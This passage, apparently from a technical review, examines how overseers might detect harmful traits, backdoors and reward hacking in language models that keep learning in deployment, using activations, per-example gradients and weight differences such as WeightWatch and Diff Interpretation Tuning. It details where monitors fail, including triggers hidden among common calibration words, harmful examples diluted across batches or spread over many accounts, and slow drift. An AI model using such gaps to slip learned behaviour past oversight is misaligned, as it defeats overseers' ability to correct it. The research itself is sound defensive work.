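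*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found no trace of the trait in the activations. The researchers compared 512 examples of subliminal data with 512 ordinary number lists, using smaller Gemma and Llama models. The average difference in activations was unrelated to the animal, and adding it to the model had no coherent effect on the model's preferences. Gradients contained a weak signal when the researchers had created the teacher by adding a vector to its activations, but not when they had prompted it. They could see this signal only because they knew which animals to look for. They suspect that the trait is transmitted through accidental connections in the weights, which would explain why an observer can't make sense of the activations.

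The two teams used different models and different ways of averaging, so both results may be correct. On balance, the evidence does not support relying on activations to catch subliminal data. Wang and colleagues' method clearly failed in one of four cases and depends on a setting chosen with the answers available. Hadley and Gultepe found nothing even though they had the correct animal vectors to compare with.

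There may be other ways to extract the information from the examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports recovering the teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would account for the data. Other methods wait until after training. Egan and colleagues look for what several weight changes have in common when the same teacher produced all the datasets, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes reading the trait from the student's LoRA adapter. These later methods may be more reliable, but they can't check the examples before the model learns from them.

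### When the model writes its own examples

Reinforcement learning creates a different problem for screening because the model writes the replies it trains on. Persona vectors are useful for screening when the training answers can be compared with the model's own, but here they are the same answers. Each reply may also look harmless on its own. A model that flatters users in one reply out of ten can learn to do it constantly if those replies earn the highest rewards.

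An overseer could compare the replies that earned high rewards with those that earned low ones. Bhalla and colleagues did something similar with chosen and rejected answers, and they expect their framework to apply beyond preference data. If OpenAI had compared the activations for ChatGPT replies that users liked and disliked, it might have seen that flattery was more common among the liked ones. But Bhalla and colleagues tested only fixed pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes different replies after each update, and some may use a trick that did not exist in the previous batch. An overseer would therefore have to repeat the comparison for every batch.

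Cursor could compare a group of replies before each update in Composer's five-hour cycle, because it collects users' reactions before it computes the new weights. A system that updated after every reply would have no group to compare.

### When the examples never form a set

Most of the results above depend on many examples at once. Wang and colleagues evaluated whole datasets and left the detection of individual bad examples to future work. With only four examples, their forecast for Reagan rose slightly, from 9.4% to 15.6%, but all four came from the biased dataset. In a live stream, the harmful examples would be mixed with thousands of harmless ones. If 1% of a batch had the flattery gap of 2.2 from the earlier calculation and the rest had none, the average gap would be 0.022.

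Scoring each example separately avoids this dilution and works well enough if the harmful examples stand out. It doesn't help with slow drift, such as the series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that Pacchiardi and colleagues imagined. Suppose the scores of ordinary examples have a standard deviation of 1, and examples in the series score only 0.02 higher on average. The random error in an average of n scores is 1/√n, so the overseer needs about 10,000 examples from the series before the difference is twice the error. If the series makes up 1% of the stream and the overseer can't tell it apart from the rest, it needs about 100 million examples from the whole stream.

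The overseer would therefore do better to keep the scores and group them by user or topic before adding them up. Topic is the more useful grouping because an attacker could spread the examples over many accounts. Bhalla and colleagues found groups as small as 0.1% of Dolci, but they had the complete dataset before training began. In online learning, a group becomes visible only as its examples accumulate, and by then the model has already trained on most of them.

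## Can a gradient be read before it is applied?

An example's activations show what the model represents while it processes the text, but not how training on the text will change the weights. The gradient does carry this information, because it depends on both the example and the current weights. An overseer who could interpret it would also meet the strictest standard for a timely warning. Interpreting the gradient is fairly simple when someone has already chosen a trait to measure, but much harder when nobody has identified the trait. The experiments below all used ordinary training runs or models with fixed weights, not models learning in deployment.

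### Forecasting the effect on a known trait

Let s be any measurement of the model that changes smoothly with the weights. It could be the log-probability of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt, or the average projection onto a persona vector over a fixed set of prompts. A count of bad answers is unsuitable, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count where it was. The overseer computes the gradient of s, written ∇s, by the same backward pass that produces the gradient of the loss. If an update changes the weights by Δw, then:

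s(w + Δw) ≈ s(w) + ∇s·Δw

This is a first-order approximation, because it treats s as linear near the current weights. In the toy model with two weights, s could be the score of a request for attack code from someone who makes no claim about their job. Only the second weight affects that score, so ∇s = (0, 1). The first update was Δw = (0.2, 0.2), which gives ∇s·Δw = 0.2. An overseer could therefore have predicted the score's rise from −0.3 to −0.1 before the update.

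Scoring the example's text could not have shown this. The formula can predict effects on prompts unrelated to the training data, which detecting emergent misalignment requires. With the insecure-code dataset, for instance, s could be the log-probability of a malicious answer to a question about marriage.

A developer could also apply the update to a spare copy of the weights and measure s there. This gives an exact answer and is often the better choice for a single update. The formula is more useful for finding which examples are responsible, because the overseer computes ∇s once and multiplies it by each example's gradient. Testing 1,000 examples separately would take 1,000 altered copies.

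A version that takes less compute uses activations instead of weights. As the training program works backwards through the model, it also computes how the loss would change if each activation changed slightly. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares the negative of this activation gradient with a persona vector for "evil", using the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions agree and −1 when they are opposite. A positive value means that training pushes the activations towards the trait. The paper uses this comparison to explain two defences. The first adds the evil vector to the activations during training, which reversed an existing push towards evil. The second, inoculation prompting, shifted the push in the same direction, but by less. Adding other vectors did not reverse the push, which suggests that the measurement responds to the trait and not just to any change in the activations.

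However, an activation gradient describes only the example that produced it. A strong push towards evil on one piece of text is a reason for suspicion, but an overseer still needs the weights to know how the model will answer other questions.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

The forecast covers only measurements that somebody has defined. For the GPT-4o update, somebody would have had to think of measuring sycophancy beforehand, which testing for it would also have required.

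Even for a well-chosen trait, the straight-line forecast can be badly wrong if s curves. Suppose the toy model's probability of complying rose smoothly with the score, p = 1/(1 + e^(−20·score)). At a score of −0.3, the probability is 0.2% and the slope is gentle, so the first-order forecast for the update is only 1.2%. The update actually moves the score to −0.1, where the probability is 11.9%. Measuring the score instead of the probability removes the error in this case, because the toy score is exactly linear. No measurement of a large model is. The next term of the approximation, ½·Δwᵀ·H·Δw, would correct for some of the curvature, but H has one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to compute in full.

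The error in the straight-line approximation depends on how far the weights move. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do arithmetic with remainders. In one test, Xu moved some of the weights along either a direction taken from the gradients or a random one, and compared how much the model's internal sensitivities changed. The change along the gradient direction was 221 times as large for a move of 0.1% of the weights' overall size and 212 times as large for 0.5%, but only 74 times as large for 5%. The approximation therefore held for small moves and failed somewhere between 0.5% and 5%. Single updates to a large model are probably small enough, but the sum of many may not be.

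Small effects also add up. The toy model's three updates raised the score by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, for a total of 0.35, but an alarm set at 0.25 per update would never have gone off. An overseer can catch this by keeping a running total, provided they recompute ∇s as the weights change and occasionally measure s directly to stop errors from accumulating.

### Splitting one gradient into labelled parts

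The company Goodfire has proposed a way to read a gradient without choosing a trait first. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, uses a sparse autoencoder, whose features already have labels in words. The method starts from the activation gradient in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. At each position t in the text, it multiplies the gradient g(t) by a feature's direction d and weights the result by how active the feature is there, f(t). It then averages over all positions:

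feature's share = average over t of f(t)·(d·g(t))

For example, a feature for pirate speech might have direction (1, 0) and activations of 3 and 1 at the two positions in a text. If the gradients at those positions are (−0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.3), multiplying each activation by the gradient's component along the feature's direction gives −1.2 and −0.2, which average −0.7. The negative sign means that more pirate speech would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen the feature.

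Goodfire gives the example of a text in which the model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths, but also make it talk like a pirate all the time. The breakdown lists the pirate features separately from the maths, along with incidental features such as encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So". A person could then decide which of these the model should learn. Goodfire suggests that a language model with a written constitution could eventually make that decision for every training example, which would amount to monitoring each update.

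The essay calls this way of understanding gradients "somewhat hacky", and it doesn't test whether the highest-ranked features match what the model goes on to learn. The formula also gives a share of zero to any feature that is inactive throughout the text, since f(t) = 0, no matter how much the update will strengthen that feature on other text. When a model is trained on insecure code, the breakdown could therefore reveal a growing tendency to malice only if a feature for malice were already active while the model processed the code. If Evans's explanation of emergent misalignment is right, such a feature may well be active, but this would need to be checked.

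Reading a part of the gradient is also easier than removing it. According to Goodfire, subtracting the pirate direction and training on the rest eventually fails, because pirate speech still lowers the training loss and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms can make the model learn only the maths. An overseer who is willing to give up the maths training can drop the whole example.

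*Backward Lens* (Katz et al., 2024), an earlier method, used the model's own vocabulary to label gradients. A language model converts its last activations into a score for every word, and applying the same conversion to a gradient gives a list of the highest-scoring words. This needs no sparse autoencoder, but a list of words is a poor description of a trait such as flattery, which can appear in almost any wording.

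### Looking for patterns across many gradients

Another approach is to collect the gradients of many examples and look for what they have in common. In 2023, a small team trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and recorded how every example changed every weight outside the word tables, which took about 882 gigabytes for one tiny model. They then looked for unusually sharp changes and the texts that caused them. The weights of one neuron changed sharply whenever the text contained "war". Switching this neuron off changed the model's prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the switch. The neuron's activations on "war" looked unremarkable, so in this case the gradients revealed a connection that the activations had not.

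The method worked badly in the early layers. Switching off one early neuron affected 330 different words, but the gradients had pointed to only eight of them. The team had also tried recording changes per batch instead of per example, and found no visible relation to the text, even though each batch held only 20 examples.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, applied a similar idea to a real language model, Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter on 5,000 ordinary requests and replies. The method has five steps:

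1. Compute a separate gradient for each example, here a list of 2.2 million numbers.
2. Compress it to 6,800 numbers and rescale them, because the loss is far more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, and those would otherwise dominate.
3. Find 500 directions, the "atoms", such that a sum of a few atoms approximates each gradient. This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, applied to gradients instead of activations.
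4. Score each atom's coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.
5. Convert the atom back into a change to the adapter's weights, and add or subtract it to see what it does.

Nobody has to specify in advance what to look for, and the most coherent atoms had obvious meanings. They corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. However, only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 457 were below 0.1. Rosser describes most as noise or overly broad mixtures. The number of examples per atom also depended heavily on one setting. Decreasing that setting tenfold raised the number from about 100 to about 2,500, and increasing it tenfold left no usable atoms.

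Rosser tested five atoms by adding them to the weights at several strengths and in both directions:

| Behaviour of the atom in Rosser | Coherence | Usual rate | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code in the reply | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
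| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

These changes are good evidence that the atoms correspond to something the model does. They also show that coherence is an unreliable guide to an atom's effect, because the atom for bulleted lists had the largest effect and one of the lowest coherence scores. An overseer who examined only the most coherent atoms would have missed it. Rosser calls the third behaviour refusal, but it consists of replies such as "Please provide the input" rather than refusals of dangerous requests.

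The main problem for live learning is that the atoms describe how the model responds, such as by correcting or classifying, more than its goals or preferences. Rosser suggests that this is partly due to the training data. A harmful lesson would probably also need a fair number of examples to produce its own atom, since the typical atom drew on about 100 of the 5,000. And the method analyses a complete dataset with fixed weights, while in online learning the data and weights both keep changing.

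*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. The paper's hypothesis is that the model computes differently when it does this, even if its reply looks normal, and that the difference appears in the gradient. For each reply, the method attaches small adapters to selected layers, computes the gradient for those adapters alone, and compresses it into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint. It then groups replies with similar fingerprints. A person inspects and labels a few replies from each group, and the rest of the group gets the same label. This suits a system like Composer better than Gradient Atoms does, because a person can give a group a new label when a new trick appears. However, the person still has to recognise the trick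 in the few replies they inspect.

### Training a reader for one concept

GRADIEND, short for gradient encoder-decoder, goes back to choosing the concept first, but learns from examples how it appears in a gradient. In Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, the concept is a switch between two German words for "the", such as "der" and "die". The researchers hide the word in a sentence and compute one gradient for the correct word and another for the wrong one. An encoder compresses the gradient g for the wrong word into a single number between −1 and 1:

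h = tanh(a·g + b)

Here a is a list of learned numbers, one per weight, b is a single learned number, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A decoder then turns h back into a list of weight changes, which should match the difference between the two gradients. After training, h should be near 1 for a switch in one direction, near −1 for the opposite switch, and near 0 for an unrelated sentence. Across six models, the correlation between these expected values and the actual ones was at least 0.5, and it was often above 0.9 for several of the German models.

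The side effects matter more to an overseer. When the researchers added the decoded changes for one combination of gender and case to the model's weights, the model often changed its choice of article in other combinations too. They concluded that the models had partly memorised which words go together instead of relying on grammatical rules. So a correct label such as "der to die, nominative" would have described only part of the update's effect.

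A reader of this kind may also fail when the concept appears in an unfamiliar form. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, trained one on positive and negative words and tested it on words it had not seen. It still separated positive from negative, but less clearly. In live use, people would constantly express a trait in ways the reader had not been trained on.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, September 2026) compared gradients with activations on 15 tasks and ten models of up to 9 billion weights. A simple difference between average activations, the same kind of direction as a persona vector, was best at detecting a known concept. The best way to change the model's behaviour was to use a difference between average gradients. Among methods that act on activations, directions built from activation gradients changed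 behaviour about twice as much as those built from the activations themselves. Features from sparse autoencoders changed it least.

The detection result doesn't rule out using gradients for monitoring, because "detection" here meant recognising whether a text expresses a concept, not whether training on the text would teach it. Activations are therefore the better choice for checking whether an example contains flattery, and they also take less compute. The result on changing behaviour suggests that gradients are a better guide to what an update will do. It also casts some doubt on Goodfire's breakdown, because a sparse autoencoder feature can fit its label well and still have little influence on the model. The researchers tested concepts such as gender, language and country, and measured the effect on a single word each time, so the results may not extend to broad traits.

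### Could a model describe its own gradients?

Africa proposes fine-tuning a model to describe gradients in ordinary language. The idea builds on ongoing research in which fine-tuned models learned to describe vectors added to their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models can notice and name such an added concept without this training, though very unreliably. A gradient over all the weights is far too large to feed into the model, so Africa's experiment would use the activation gradient at one layer, which has the same number of dimensions as the model's activations there.

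To learn the task, the model needs gradients paired with correct descriptions, but no such dataset exists. Africa proposes creating one with a "virtual step". The researcher takes a prompt and a correction, computes the activation gradient, and subtracts it from the activations without changing any weights. This shifts the model's predictions, and a stronger model describes the shift. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "London" less, the description might be "Geographical correction from UK to France".

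Next, the researcher trains a small additional component that feeds the gradient into the model while the model processes a prompt. The researcher then asks the model what the gradient would change. Because the model might guess the answer from the prompt, the final test pairs a gradient from a history mistake with a biology question. The model passes if its answer describes a correction to a historical date.

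The note is a proposal and contains no results. In a related paper, *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a model to describe weight updates in words after the updates had been applied.

The mismatched topics are a good control against guessing, but the virtual step may produce descriptions that are too narrow, because it records how predictions shift on the prompt that produced the gradient. For an example of insecure code, the description would probably be something like "leave out the input check". A reader trained on such descriptions would learn to report the immediate correction, but not that the update will also lead to malicious advice about marriage. The researcher could try to fix this by applying a real update to a copy of the weights and describing how the copy answers unrelated questions. This would slow only the reader's training, and the reader might learn to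 recognise broader effects from the gradient alone.

### The optimizer changes the gradient

All these methods interpret the gradient, not the change that the optimizer applies. Xu lists how the two differ in AdamW, a widely used optimizer. AdamW mixes in gradients from earlier steps (momentum), rescales each weight's gradient based on the size of that weight's recent gradients, and shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, whatever the examples contain. If the model trains on several tasks together, their gradients can also partly cancel before the optimizer receives them.

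The rescaling alone can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose the gradient for the two toy weights is (−0.8, −0.008), and recent gradients have had about the same sizes. With a learning rate of 0.25, the plain rule moves the weights by 0.2 and 0.002, while an optimizer that divides each entry by its usual size moves both by 0.25. A forecast from the raw gradient would therefore be 125 times too small for the second weight, which might control whether strangers can get attack code.

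Xu measured how much information these changes hide by using the sensitivity test described above to compare directions taken from AdamW's updates with those from the raw gradients. For models that learned a single kind of arithmetic, the update directions had about 3 to 9 times the effect of a random direction, and the gradient directions about 100 to 330 times. For a model that learned four kinds at once, the update directions had no more effect than random ones, even though the model learned all four. When Xu computed a separate gradient for each kind, the gradient directions had 20 to 45 times the effect of a random direction.

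For a single kind of arithmetic, a strong relation between the gradient and the measured sensitivities is nearly guaranteed, as Xu points out, because both come from largely the same derivatives. The result for four kinds is more informative and suggests that an update from mixed data can hide what the model is learning from each part. Xu did not test this outside toy models.

An overseer therefore needs both the raw gradient and the optimizer's actual update, Δw. The raw gradient, split by task if possible, is better for working out what the examples teach. The forecast for a known trait should use Δw, which the training program can compute and hold back until the check is complete. Dividing that forecast among the examples is harder than making it for the whole update, because the optimizer's rescaling depends on all the examples and on earlier batches.

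With momentum at a common setting, each update takes 10% from the new gradient and 90% from a running average of the old ones. Ignoring the rescaling, a harmful batch therefore has only a tenth of its total direct effect immediately and the rest over the following updates. An overseer who notices the batch one step too late can still prevent most of that effect by removing its gradient from the running average. If the overseer restores the old weights but doesn't correct the average, the harmful gradient will keep affecting later updates.

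### One harmful example in a large batch

Averaging over a batch can hide a harmful example. Suppose an overseer scores how strongly each example's gradient points in a harmful direction. Ordinary examples score zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and one harmful example scores 5. Among 1,000 examples, it stands out if the overseer reads each gradient separately. In the batch average, it adds 5/1,000 = 0.005, while the random error of that average is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. The batch would need about 13 such examples for their effect to be twice the random error.

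The averaging also weakens what the model learns from the example, so a single example does little damage. The danger is a stream of data with one such example in every batch. The combined effect of these examples grows in proportion to the number of batches, while the random error grows only with the square root of that number, so a running total would eventually reveal them. With these numbers, the effect reaches twice the error after about 160 batches, which would take about 33 days in a system that made one update every five hours.

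A running total could also miss harm that depends on a cue, as in Dubiński and colleagues' mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. The helpful examples might have cancelled the coding examples' push towards misbehaviour on plain questions, so a forecast based on those questions would have stayed near zero. Reading the gradients of the coding examples separately would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

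Training programs normally compute only the batch average, so an overseer has to request a separate gradient for each example. Checking for a known trait takes little storage, since the program can multiply each gradient by ∇s, keep the resulting number and discard the gradient. To look for unknown traits, an overseer has to keep the gradients and compare them. Xu estimates that storing 512 gradients would take about 2 terabytes for a model with a billion weights, and many current models are far larger. Rosser avoided this by training only an adapter and compressing each example's gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. That was enough to find bulleted lists and grammar correction. It may not be enough to find a rare harmful trait, because the compression keeps the directions that matter most across the whole dataset, and a handful of harmful examples has little influence on which directions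 are kept.

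## Can the accumulated weight change be read?

Storing a weight difference takes far less space than storing thousands of gradients. The developer saves a checkpoint before training and another after it, then subtracts the old weights from the new. The difference includes the effects of the optimizer's rescaling and momentum, so it describes the change the model actually went through. However, it doesn't show which example caused which part of the change, and it can't be calculated until the new weights exist. To get a warning before an update takes effect, the developer has to train a spare copy of the model and inspect that.

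The experiments in this section all concern models after ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, not models learning in deployment.

### Splitting the difference into directions

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W turns an incoming list of activations a into an outgoing list Wa, so if training changes W by ΔW, the same input produces an extra output of ΔW·a. Nobody can interpret the millions of entries in ΔW one at a time. A standard technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler pieces, with the largest first:

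ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. When an activation points along v₁, the weight change adds σ₁ times u₁ to the output. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0, 2) and (0.1, 0). Its largest piece has v₁ = (0, 1), u₁ = (1, 0) and strength 2, while the other has strength 0.1. If the second input number stood for a secret phrase and the first output number for willingness to comply, the large piece would be a backdoor. In a real model, the directions have no such labels.

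SVD adds little for a very small update. Under the plain update rule, training on one token changes a matrix by the product of two vectors, the activation that entered the matrix and the gradient at its output. SVD would find only that one piece, and the overseer already has both vectors. SVD becomes useful when thousands of tokens have contributed, because what many of them have in common builds up into one strong piece.

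A LoRA adapter stores its weight change as a product BA, and doubling B while halving A gives the same product. A tool trained to read B and A directly could learn differences that don't affect the weight change. To avoid this, *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses SVD to convert every adapter to one standard form before a second network reads it. The paper reports strong results at classifying adapters and predicting their performance without running the underlying model. But such a classifier has to learn its categories from labelled adapters, so it suits known kinds of harm better than new ones.

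### Watching the new directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) turns these directions into a monitor called WeightWatch. In each layer, the method takes the matrix at the end of the attention block, which combines information from different words, and the matrix at the end of the MLP block, which processes each word separately. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix's ΔW. The monitor runs on ordinary conversations, measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and every direction, and records the lowest and highest values.

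After this calibration, the monitor flags any message in which even one token falls outside any of the ranges. For example, if tokens in normal messages have stayed between −0.10 and 0.25 on some direction, the monitor flags a message with a token at 0.60. It then widens the range to include the new value, so a second message with the same trigger might pass. An overseer would do better to keep the old range until someone has looked at the flagged message.

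A probe for backdoors needs examples of the backdoor in use. WeightWatch doesn't, because its directions come from the weights. The researchers tested it on models trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger:

| How the model acquired the backdoor | Triggered prompts flagged before the reply | Triggered completions flagged | False positives on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
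| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97% to 100% | 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights, three kinds of trigger | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned data | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

On all but one model, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions with under 1% false positives. On the five reinforcement-learning models, an existing detector that uses only the model's outputs caught 0.3% to 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false positive rate. Measuring the total change in activations worked well on two of these models and badly on the other three. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the poor results to the training, which taught the models to refuse harmful requests as well as to obey the trigger. Because both behaviors changed the activations a lot, a single total can't separate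 them, but measuring individual directions can.

The exception in the table is a model whose triggers included the words "2024" and "OpenAI". Those words are common in the calibration conversations, so the monitor had probably learned to treat them as normal. When the researchers trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the share of flagged prompts rose to 53%, but the share of flagged completions rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

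Still, the same failure could also happen in online learning. The obvious choice for calibration is recent conversations with users, some of which the model has just trained on. If an attacker's trigger occurs in them, the monitor will treat it as normal. Calibrating on conversations from before the model started learning would avoid this, but would cause more false alarms as people's questions change.

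WeightWatch was also less consistent on models trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of answers to questions about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of answers about hazardous biology and computer security from another model.

### How much calibration does it take?

The false positive rate depends on how many normal messages the monitor has processed. Suppose it has recorded n − 1 of them and another normal message arrives. If all n come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the lowest value on a given direction. The new message therefore has a 1/n chance of falling below the range and a 1/n chance of falling above it. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of these:

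false positive rate ≤ 2t/n

A model with 32 layers, two matrices per layer and 20 directions per matrix has t = 32·2·20 = 1,280 directions. To guarantee a rate of 1%, the monitor needs n = 2·1,280/0.01 = 256,000 normal messages. The real program differs slightly, because it skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's.

In practice, far fewer messages were enough. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 50,000 conversations for the backdoor experiments and set aside a tenth of them to measure false positives. With the remaining 45,000, the formula guarantees only a false positive rate of at most 5.7%, but the measured rate stayed below 1%. One likely reason is that an odd message tends to fall outside several ranges, and the formula counts each one as a separate chance of a false alarm.

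The guarantee also requires new messages to resemble the calibration messages. On 1,000 prompts from a different collection of chats, the rate rose to 1.1% for one of the reinforcement-learning models and 1.3% for another. It would probably rise by a similar amount on a service whose users change their habits over the year.

### What if the weights change first?

Every update changes the activations and also ΔW, which determines the directions WeightWatch should monitor. If the overseer keeps the old directions, the monitor may miss what the model has just learned. If the overseer computes new ones, it has to calibrate their ranges from scratch.

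Waiting for fresh traffic would often take too long. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would need about two and a half days to collect 256,000, and a loop like Composer's could replace the weights twelve times in that time. The developer could instead rerun saved conversations through each new checkpoint. Processing 256,000 conversations in five hours would mean handling about 14 per second, while 50,000 would mean about three per second. A large company could probably do this, but it would have to repeat the process after every update.

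The overseer must also choose which old weights to subtract. Subtracting the previous checkpoint isolates the latest update but can miss a slow drift. Subtracting the original release includes the whole drift, but after months of learning, a harmful direction could fall outside the top 20 because the difference also includes everything useful the model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan compared each model with a single fixed starting point, so their results don't show which choice is better. They found that some subtraction is needed, because applying SVD to the new weights alone flagged anywhere from 7% to 100% of triggered completions, depending on the model, even with about 10% false positives.

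WeightWatch also flags a new behaviour when somebody uses it, not when the model learns it. In most of the tests it flagged the triggered prompt before the model had written anything, so an operator could have withheld even the first harmful reply. But if nobody types the trigger, nothing falls outside the ranges, and the overseer won't find out that the model has a backdoor.

The directions seem to form early. In the runs that fine-tuned all the weights, the backdoors became reliable after roughly 250 steps. At step 100, after about 400 training examples, WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three trigger types and between 71% and 84% for the third. However, half of the training examples contained the trigger, far more than an attacker could usually achieve in a live data stream, and the researchers knew which trigger to type.

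### Putting the directions into words

An alarm shows only that a message was unusual. To find out what the directions related to, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three openly available models. For each direction, they asked GPT-5.1 to summarise ten conversations from the top of its range and, separately, ten from the bottom, using at most ten words for each set.

The labels led to at least one new finding. Emoji appeared in 26 of the labels for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. When the researchers wrote 50 prompts that suited an emoji response, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%, the reverse of the order their label counts suggested.

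Politics did not appear in any of OLMo's labels, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of the training examples that the researchers sampled dealt with it. The researchers suggest that training data can cover a subject without changing the model's behaviour much. The short labels may also have left out some information. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics, and the other eight were about unrelated subjects such as programming. The ten-word label described the texts only as breaking off in the middle of a sentence.

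An overseer could use such labels as leads and test each one with ordinary prompts. Like the alarm, though, the labels can only describe behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so they would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears, however many conversations there are.

### Comparing the difference with a known trait

In a 2025 method called contrastive weight vectors, the overseer prepares a direction in weight space for a trait such as "evil". The overseer can later check a new weight difference without any conversations, by measuring how closely it aligns with that direction.

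To build the direction, the researchers first prompt a model to answer simple questions in an evil manner and fine-tune a copy of it on the answers, leaving the prompt out. They fine-tune another copy on answers from the opposite prompt. The direction is the difference between the two sets of weights:

w = θ(evil) − θ(good)

Subtracting one fine-tune from the other removes what both learned, such as the style and length of the answers. If the evil copy's weights moved by (3, 4) and the good copy's by (−3, 4), then w = (6, 0), and the shared movement of 4 is gone. For a new weight difference τ, the overseer calculates the cosine similarity:

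cos(w, τ) = w·τ / (|w|·|τ|)

A difference of (0.3, 0.4) has a cosine of 0.6 with this direction, while a difference of (0, 0.5) has a cosine of 0. In a real model, the cosines would be much smaller. Two random directions among 10 million weights typically have a cosine of about 1/√10,000,000, or 0.0003, so even 0.01 would be far above chance. But fine-tuned models also resemble each other for harmless reasons, so an overseer has to measure harmless fine-tunes to learn what cosines are normal.

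The researchers tested this on models with emergent misalignment and on control models. With a few exceptions, the cosine similarity with the evil direction predicted which weight differences came from the misaligned training. The method needed no prompt that made the model misbehave, so it could in principle warn about a dormant behaviour. There is also some evidence that the directions have a real connection to the trait. Adding a weight vector for sycophancy to a model changed its behaviour, and the change often carried over to unfamiliar questions better than with a persona vector.

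The method's developers are cautious about using it for monitoring. They doubt that anyone could do much with a single, possibly unreliable number for evilness, since it does not show what the model would do or which training caused it. They also point out that the example answers show misconduct that people can recognise, and subtler misalignment might leave a different trace. Finally, the cosine could stay low if a model behaves badly because of reasoning it works out during a conversation, without training having made its character worse.

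The cosine also shrinks as a model learns more useful things, even if its movement in the evil direction stays the same. If the weights move by 1 unit in the evil direction and by 20 units in unrelated, useful ones, the cosine is only about 0.05, while the projection, w·τ/|w|, is still 1. Projections from successive updates also add up to the projection of the total difference, but cosines don't. An overseer would probably want the cosine for a single update and the projection for the running total.

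### Training a model to explain its own change

A single number can't describe a change that nobody expected. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get the changed model to describe the change in words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains a small LoRA adapter that an overseer can add to any fine-tuned version of the same starting model. With the adapter, the model should answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"

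To train the adapter A, the researchers create many fine-tuned models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a known change that a short text y describes. They then minimise:

average over i of −log P(yᵢ | question, Mᵢ with A)

This loss is low when every model, with the adapter added, gives a high probability to its own correct description. The question is always the same and only the weights differ between models, so the adapter can't learn to guess the answer from the wording.

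In the main experiment, each model had a hidden topic, such as basketball. If a message began with the right code, the model filled its answer with references to that topic. Otherwise it answered normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored how well each attempt to identify the topic matched the real one, from 1 to 5, where 5 means practically the same topic. DIT averaged 4.76 on a version of Qwen with 4 billion weights and 4.82 on a similar Gemma model. Asking the Qwen models directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. An agent built on GPT-5.1 didn't do well either, even with 100 questions.

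The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each model on 100 news stories about one event and had it state the headline that the stories shared. However, an adapter trained for one task was useless for the other, as these scores for the Qwen model show:

| Adapter | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
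| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

DIT could not find the triggers either. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test models for each of the five starting models. They suspect that triggers are harder to find than topics. It may be clear that a password-checking program can only output "yes" or "no", but not which password produces "yes". An overseer would then learn what a model might do but not when, and so would not know which prompts to test.

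### Reporting behaviour that a model has learned to hide

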